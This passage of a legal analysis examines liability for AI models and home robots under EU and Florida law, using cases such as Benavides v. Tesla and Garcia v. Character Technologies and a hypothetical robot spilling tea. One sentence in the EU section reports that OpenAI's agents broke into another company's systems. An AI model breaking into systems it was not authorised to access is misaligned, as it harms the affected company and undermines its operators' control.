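The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier to bring by setting rules on disclosing evidence about high-risk AI and by presuming a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that on 22 October 2026 the Parliament debated whether to bring the proposal back, and that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

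Socialist and Green MEPs want new liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba calling the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak said AI companies should be liable for harm, just as a manufacturer is when a phone charger explodes. She wants the rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the AI Act amendments, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which don't apply yet.

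The disagreement doesn't completely follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says the centre-right MEP Axel Voss is among those who see gaps in the law. Uuk is concerned that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies run experiments that cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems this summer, and the Commission is investigating.

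Neither main argument fits the scalding case well. The new Product Liability Directive already treats the maker of a defective AI model much like the maker of a defective charger. But the AI Act is a poor reason to reject liability rules, because it doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. Kokalari could have made a stronger case by citing the Product Liability Directive.

A revived law would add little to the visitor's claim against the two companies, but it could help with claims that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. If the gearbox arm wrecks a conveyor, the factory can't use the Directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes property used only for work. A care home that carelessly runs a robot with a known problem isn't the robot's manufacturer, so an injured resident would need a fault-based claim against the home. A company could also argue that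 a model it was still testing had never been on the market or in service. A short law aimed at these cases would be easier to justify than a second set of rules for products that the Directive already covers.

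## Injury claims in United States courts

If the robot had scalded the visitor in Miami, she would sue under Florida law, since each state has its own rules on injuries. Florida's rules also governed the two most relevant recent lawsuits, one over a car on Autopilot and one over a chatbot. The visitor could sue without having bought the robot, because Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. But Florida has no equivalent of the EU rule that lets a court presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

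### Two tests for a defective design

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how the Restatements' approach to products changed. Under the 1965 version, courts asked whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, which suited cases such as bottles that exploded because the glass was cracked. Later claimants increasingly argued that a product was dangerous even when built as intended, so courts began to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. The 1998 version went further and required the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey reports that this demanding test has not spread widely, although most courts now compare risks and benefits in some way.

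Florida courts use two tests for design defects, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in the Autopilot case. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Florida's Supreme Court declined in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design in every case, so the visitor could rely on the consumer expectations test alone.

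People have few settled expectations of home robots, so the company's own advertising would probably determine what they expect. In the Autopilot case, the trial judge's opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. A company that advertises a robot serving tea to a family can hardly argue that people didn't expect it to do so safely.

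### The Autopilot verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest example of a jury applying these tests to a machine that partly controls itself. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's safety features. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

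The claimants identified three missing features. Geofencing would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera would have checked that he was watching the road, and automatic braking would have responded to hazards outside his lane. The first two limit when a driver can use the software, and only the third would have changed how the car reacted to its surroundings. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly responsible.

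The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that the three features were not standard in the industry. This objection has some merit under the consumer expectations test. But Florida's state-of-the-art rule refers to scientific and technical knowledge at the time of manufacture, and engineers may know how to build a feature years before it becomes common. The Chamber's better objection is that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might make a car brake for things that aren't there and get hit from behind. Robot makers will often be able to make a similar argument, because a robot that stops more readily may also spill or drop more.

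In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026, when the Chamber and others filed briefs. A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, so the next jury could reject the same three features. A ruling on the appeal would matter more for robots, especially if the judges decide whether a maker must add a safeguard that no competitor offers.

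### When the design is a set of weights

An expert can't pick out the one number among several billion that made the robot brake too hard, or suggest a better one. The visitor doesn't have to do this, just as the Autopilot claimants didn't have to rewrite Tesla's software. She has at least four practical alternatives:

| Alternative design | Her evidence | The company's best reply |
|---|---|---|
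| The previous checkpoint | Fewer spills before the update | The new one is safer at other tasks |
| The same model with different training | A later checkpoint that spills less | Nobody knew of this training method at the time |
| A controller that limits how hard the robot brakes with a full mug | Published tests of such controllers | The robot takes longer to stop for people |
| A robot that only carries lidded cups | Lids cost very little | Customers want a robot that serves ordinary mugs |

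The third is probably the strongest, because it doesn't change the weights and she can estimate the delay it would add. Suppose again that 10,000 robots each serve two hot drinks a day, or 7.3 million a year, and spill one in 5,000, for a total of 1,460 spills a year. In the test that Tsai and colleagues reported, a controller that allowed for the liquid's movement took 0.14 seconds longer to stop. At one stop per drink, this adds about 100 seconds a year for each robot. If the controller prevented even half the spills, a jury could easily decide that leaving it out was unreasonable, though it should also consider the extra distance a robot would need to stop for a child.

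The previous checkpoint is a riskier choice. It already exists and the company has used it in thousands of homes, but it might be worse at something more dangerous than spilling tea. The fine-tuning in *VLA-Retain* showed that an update can bring both gains and losses, so a company might show that the new checkpoint spilled more tea but dropped fewer knives. The jury would then have to compare the two versions across all their tasks, and the company has most of the data.

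Updates also make Florida's state-of-the-art rule hard to apply. If the company built the robot in June 2027 and released the checkpoint in spring 2028, it might argue that only knowledge from 2027 counts. The statute doesn't mention updates. The sensible reading is that knowledge from 2028 counts, because the plaintiff blames the checkpoint and the company made it that year. Otherwise, a company could keep improving a robot's abilities for years while a court judged its safety by what engineers knew when the robot left the factory.

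### When the robot does something inexplicable

An alternative design is less useful to the claimant if the robot stopped gently and then inexplicably poured the tea over her leg. For this kind of accident, American courts have the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect without identifying a specific one if the accident is of a kind that usually results from a defect and other causes don't fully explain it. Florida's version comes from *Cassisi v. Maytag*, a 1981 case about a fire that the claimants blamed on a clothes dryer. Under that version, a malfunction in normal use supports an inference that the product was defective both at the time of the accident and when the company sold it.

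The doctrine fits the inexplicable pour well, but it helps less if the robot spilled the tea while hurrying, since the company can say that the robot did what the host asked and spilled as any waiter might. The doctrine also lets a court infer that the product was defective when sold. A dryer that catches fire probably was, but the robot may have been fine until the update. The visitor would answer that the company also supplied the updated checkpoint, so it is enough that the checkpoint was defective when released.

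### Is a model a product?

The robot is clearly a product, but Florida has no statute that defines software as a product, as the EU directive does. This matters for her claim against the American company that supplied the model. The nearest ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the app. The judge drew on an earlier Florida case in which a man blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver who hit him.

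The distinction helps the visitor, because a command to brake isn't an idea, and it caused her burn without persuading her of anything. If the robot had told her that the tea was cool enough to drink, the company could argue that the harm came from the robot's words. The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge was not prepared to accept this argument at that early stage, and it would be much weaker for signals to a motor.

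No appeals court has reviewed the ruling. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties settled in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a trend that began with social media. Goldman is more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* and warns that early wins may give claimants false hope. The visitor could cite the ruling, but she would be wise not to rely on strict liability alone against the model's supplier.

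### When the model's supplier has to pay

Even if the model is a product, the American company supplied only part of the robot. Under the component parts doctrine, the supplier of a part is liable only if a defect in the part itself caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building the part into the finished product and the combination created a defect that caused the harm.

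Suppose the checkpoint tends to brake hard whatever the robot is carrying. This might be harmless in a robot that moves laundry, so the American company could argue that the defect comes from combining its model with a robot that serves hot drinks. The visitor would then have to show that the company participated substantially in combining them. Her case is good if the company's engineers fine-tuned the model on recordings from this robot, wrote the standing prompt and decided that no limit on braking was necessary, but weak if they sent every customer the same checkpoint and never saw the robot.

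*Garcia* suggests when a company that supplies technology for an AI product might be liable as a component maker. Google argued that it had not made Character.AI. The judge said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But the plaintiff, Garcia, also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, along with computing power that the app could not have run without. The judge decided that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component maker. The court in an earlier Florida case had found that designing car seats together with the carmaker Saturn was not enough to make the supplier liable, because most parts have to be designed to fit a finished product.

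These decisions leave it uncertain how courts would treat a company that adapts its model to one customer's robot. Adapting the model resembles designing a seat to fit a car, but the company may also run the model on its own servers and keep changing it after the sale. Supplying a planner like ER 2, which Google offers to any developer over the internet, is probably further from substantial participation, even though the robot can't plan without it. The supplier could still be liable if the planner itself was defective.

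Contract terms won't necessarily protect the supplier. Sharkey argues that developers of general-purpose models may remain liable for a defective component even if they try to disclaim responsibility for products that others build on it. Google's ban on using ER 2 for safety-critical work could still help it shift blame to the robot maker, as it could in the EU.

The maker of a robot body can face the reverse problem. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a 2019 maritime case, companies had sold turbines without the asbestos parts they needed. The US Supreme Court held that a maker must warn of a danger if its product requires a part, it knows or should know that the part is likely to make the whole dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. A humanoid sold without a model needs one to work. If the maker learns that popular models let the humanoid fall on people, a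 claimant could use the same reasoning to argue that it should have warned buyers. Florida courts wouldn't have to follow a maritime ruling, however.

### Warnings and carelessness

The Chamber argues that Florida law doesn't require warnings about obvious dangers. Hot tea is an obvious danger, but it is less obvious that telling a robot to "hurry up" makes it brake hard enough to empty a mug. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an organisation for insurance and litigation professionals, thinks failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring over home robots. He suggests that makers should warn buyers if a robot misinterprets commands or can't reliably distinguish a child from an adult.

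The visitor must also show that a warning would have prevented the burn. In Florida, a claimant who didn't read the existing warnings normally loses on this point. The visitor never had the manual, so she would have to argue that her host would have read a better warning and acted on it. Megan Garcia similarly argued that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger, and the judge accepted this as enough to proceed. If the host had never opened the manual, the robot maker would have a strong reply. A warning that the robot speaks before it sets off with a full mug would avoid this problem.

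A seller's duty to warn can continue after the sale. The 1998 Restatement supports such a duty when the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that its product poses a substantial risk. A robot maker that receives dozens of reports of spills can contact every owner, and it could stop the robots from carrying full mugs until it has a fix.

To prove negligence, the visitor needs evidence of how the companies behaved. For example, they may have approved the checkpoint without testing it with a full mug, or ignored reports of spills from a trial. Under Florida law, a company has a duty of care when it creates a foreseeable risk that it is in a position to control. The *Garcia* judge found that releasing the app to the public could meet this standard. A model supplier that sends out checkpoints every few months clearly has some control over the risk, while a university group that published its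 weights three years ago and can't withdraw them has much less. The group could still have been careless when it published them.

### Dividing the fault

In *Benavides*, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $129 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment when the driver was mainly to blame.

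In most Florida cases, each defendant pays only its share of the compensation. Suppose the visitor's losses are $100,000 and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the robot maker, 25% on the model supplier and 15% on the host who told the robot to hurry. She can collect $60,000 from the robot maker and $25,000 from the supplier. If the supplier is bankrupt, she loses the $25,000. In the EU, either company would owe her the full amount.

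Her own fault would also reduce her compensation. If she had overridden a clear warning and the jury found her 30% responsible, she would lose 30% of it. Since 2023, Florida has usually denied compensation to claimants who are more than half responsible.

A jury will probably blame the people around a home robot less than the Tesla jury blamed McGee. Tesla told drivers to supervise Autopilot at all times, but families buy a home robot so that it can do chores such as carrying tea without supervision. A company could try to shift blame to the family by telling owners to supervise every task, but that would take away a main reason to buy the robot.

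The same rule could reduce how much the worker at the gearbox factory recovers. In Florida, as in most states, workers' compensation normally replaces any claim against her employer. Suppose the factory deleted the instruction to put hot parts on the cooling rack, and she burned her hand. A jury could put 70% of the fault on the factory even though she can't sue it. She would then get 30% of her damages from the companies that supplied the cell, plus workers' compensation benefits.

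Following a standard wouldn't settle any of these cases. The jury found Tesla liable even though, according to the Chamber, the Model S met or exceeded all the industry standards of 2019. The Chamber also argues that such compliance rules out punitive damages under Florida law, and the appeals court may now have to decide whether it does. Florida presumes that a product is not defective if it complies with relevant mandatory government safety rules, but ISO standards are voluntary, and Stewart says no coherent American framework governs home humanoids. Following ISO 13482 would therefore only be evidence of care.

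### A safety engineer's lawsuit

*Gruendel v. Figure AI* concerns a humanoid robot, but it is not an injury claim. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure, an American company that wants to sell general-purpose humanoids for homes and workplaces. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), he alleges that impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than double the force needed to break an adult's skull, and that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, according to Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025).

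Gruendel can win by showing that Figure fired him unlawfully, without the court deciding whether the robot is defective. Being strong enough to break a skull doesn't by itself make a robot defective, since almost any industrial arm is that strong and safeguards can prevent the injury. But if the case goes far enough, both sides will have to exchange test results and internal messages. Someone hurt by a similar robot could use such records to show what the company knew, which matters for negligence and especially for punitive damages.

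In 2026, Stewart wrote that the first serious home-robot injury lawsuit was still to come. He expects it to resemble the early Autopilot cases, with disputes over company data and arguments that the user misused the robot. He also says a robot's design is hard to define because its neural network keeps rewriting itself, but this is true only of robots that learn after sale. If the weights are frozen, the design is the checkpoint running when the accident happened.

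### Negligence or strict liability

Legal scholars disagree about which kind of claim injured people should mainly rely on. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues for negligence as the main basis of claims over foundation models, the large pretrained models behind most recent AI systems, because it is flexible enough for technology that changes quickly and has many uses. Product liability fits poorly with models that a company gives away or uses only internally. If the American company's robot scalded a visitor to its laboratory, there might be no sale and no product, but the visitor could still sue for negligence.

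Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the customer. This argument is strong when applied to a model that speeds up medical research. It is weaker for a robot that serves tea, because most of the benefit goes to the household that bought it, and the company can charge that household for the cost of safety.

Negligence law requires an injured person to prove that a company was careless, which is difficult for an outsider. Ramakrishnan would therefore add a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A robot that pours tea over a guest would meet this test. The company could still try to persuade the jury that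 it had been careful, which is not a defense under strict liability.

Sharkey prefers product liability because it focuses on the product instead of the developer's practices, which are often opaque. The visitor could prove her case with spill rates and evidence of a better controller, without knowing who approved the checkpoint. In practice, product liability and negligence overlap, because a jury deciding whether a design was reasonable, given the alternatives, considers much the same evidence as one deciding whether the designer was careful.

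They would differ much more if courts treated every failure as a manufacturing defect. If the company trained its robot never to spill, a claimant could argue that every spill departs from the intended design. The company would then pay for every spill, even if its robots spilled far less than people do, and it could reduce its liability by training them to a lower standard. Courts can avoid this by returning to the test of what an ordinary consumer would expect, since few people expect any machine to be perfect.

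The most important disagreement is over whether liability helps uncover risks. Sharkey says that lawsuits bring risks to light and encourage companies to keep testing after a sale, as they have with medicines. Ramakrishnan fears that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating dangers, because doing so creates evidence against them. The medicines example depends partly on the FDA, which makes drug companies submit trial data before a sale and update their warnings afterwards. Makers of home robots have no such regulator in the United States, so Ramakrishnan's worry is more serious for them. Both scholars conclude that liability must be combined with regulation before sale.

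### Bills in the states

State legislatures could change these rules, and some proposals would expand liability while others would limit it. In Florida, Senator Tom Leek proposed limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowing punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that his bill died in committee on 13 March 2026, though he can file it again next session. The bill would have helped Tesla in a case like *Benavides*, but it covered driving systems and would not have applied to a robot in a kitchen.

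The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from July 2026 that any state could adopt, would expand liability instead. It would make every "frontier AI model" a product and its developer a manufacturer. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompt-writing would not count as alterations. The American company would therefore usually remain liable even after the German company adapted its model, and the visitor could avoid most of the argument about component parts.

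The bill would also let her collect the full $100,000 from any company whose actions helped cause the burn. It would cancel contract terms that make a robot maker cover the developer's liability. Developers would have to keep test results and records of the model's behaviour for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. This partly answers Ramakrishnan, because a company that avoided looking for dangers would have no tests to show the jury.

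The bill's definitions are too broad for robots. A model counts as "frontier" if it can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death or substantial injury without meaningful human control. A fairly small VLA model in a strong robot would probably qualify. If so, its developer would be covered even if training took far fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that the bill suggests as a threshold for developers, because the bill also counts anyone who develops or controls a frontier model as a developer. For comparison, training a language model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion word fragments takes about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The bill has no exemption for open-source models, so university researchers who released such a model free of charge could be liable as manufacturers, whereas the EU exempts them.

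A "deployer" is anyone who uses a frontier model, including for their own purposes. If the model was defective and the host helped cause the spill by saying "hurry up", the host could be liable for the full $100,000, along with two companies. The host could then seek contributions from the companies, but few families would want to sue a robot maker over spilled tea.

The bill also mixes the model's safety with its developer's conduct. A court deciding whether a model is defective must consider how well the developer tested it and protected its weights from theft. Testing is relevant to the spilled tea, but security against theft usually isn't. A developer could also follow every procedure and still release a model that burns people. Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence looks stronger here, since courts already examine conduct in negligence cases and require the claimant to connect it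 to her injury.

Business groups would probably repeat the Chamber's argument about the Autopilot verdict, that large and unpredictable awards discourage companies from adding new safety features. They would have some grounds, because under the bill following a standard or the state of the art would not by itself protect a developer, though a robot maker in Florida can already be liable after following every standard. The stronger objection is that the bill shifts liability towards the model's developer even when the robot maker could have prevented the accident more cheaply, as it could here with a limit on braking. The jury could still assign the robot maker the larger share, but the visitor might collect the full award from the developer first. A state adopting the bill could exclude people who use a robot at home from the definition of a deployer, and tell courts to consider only the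 safety practices connected to the injury.
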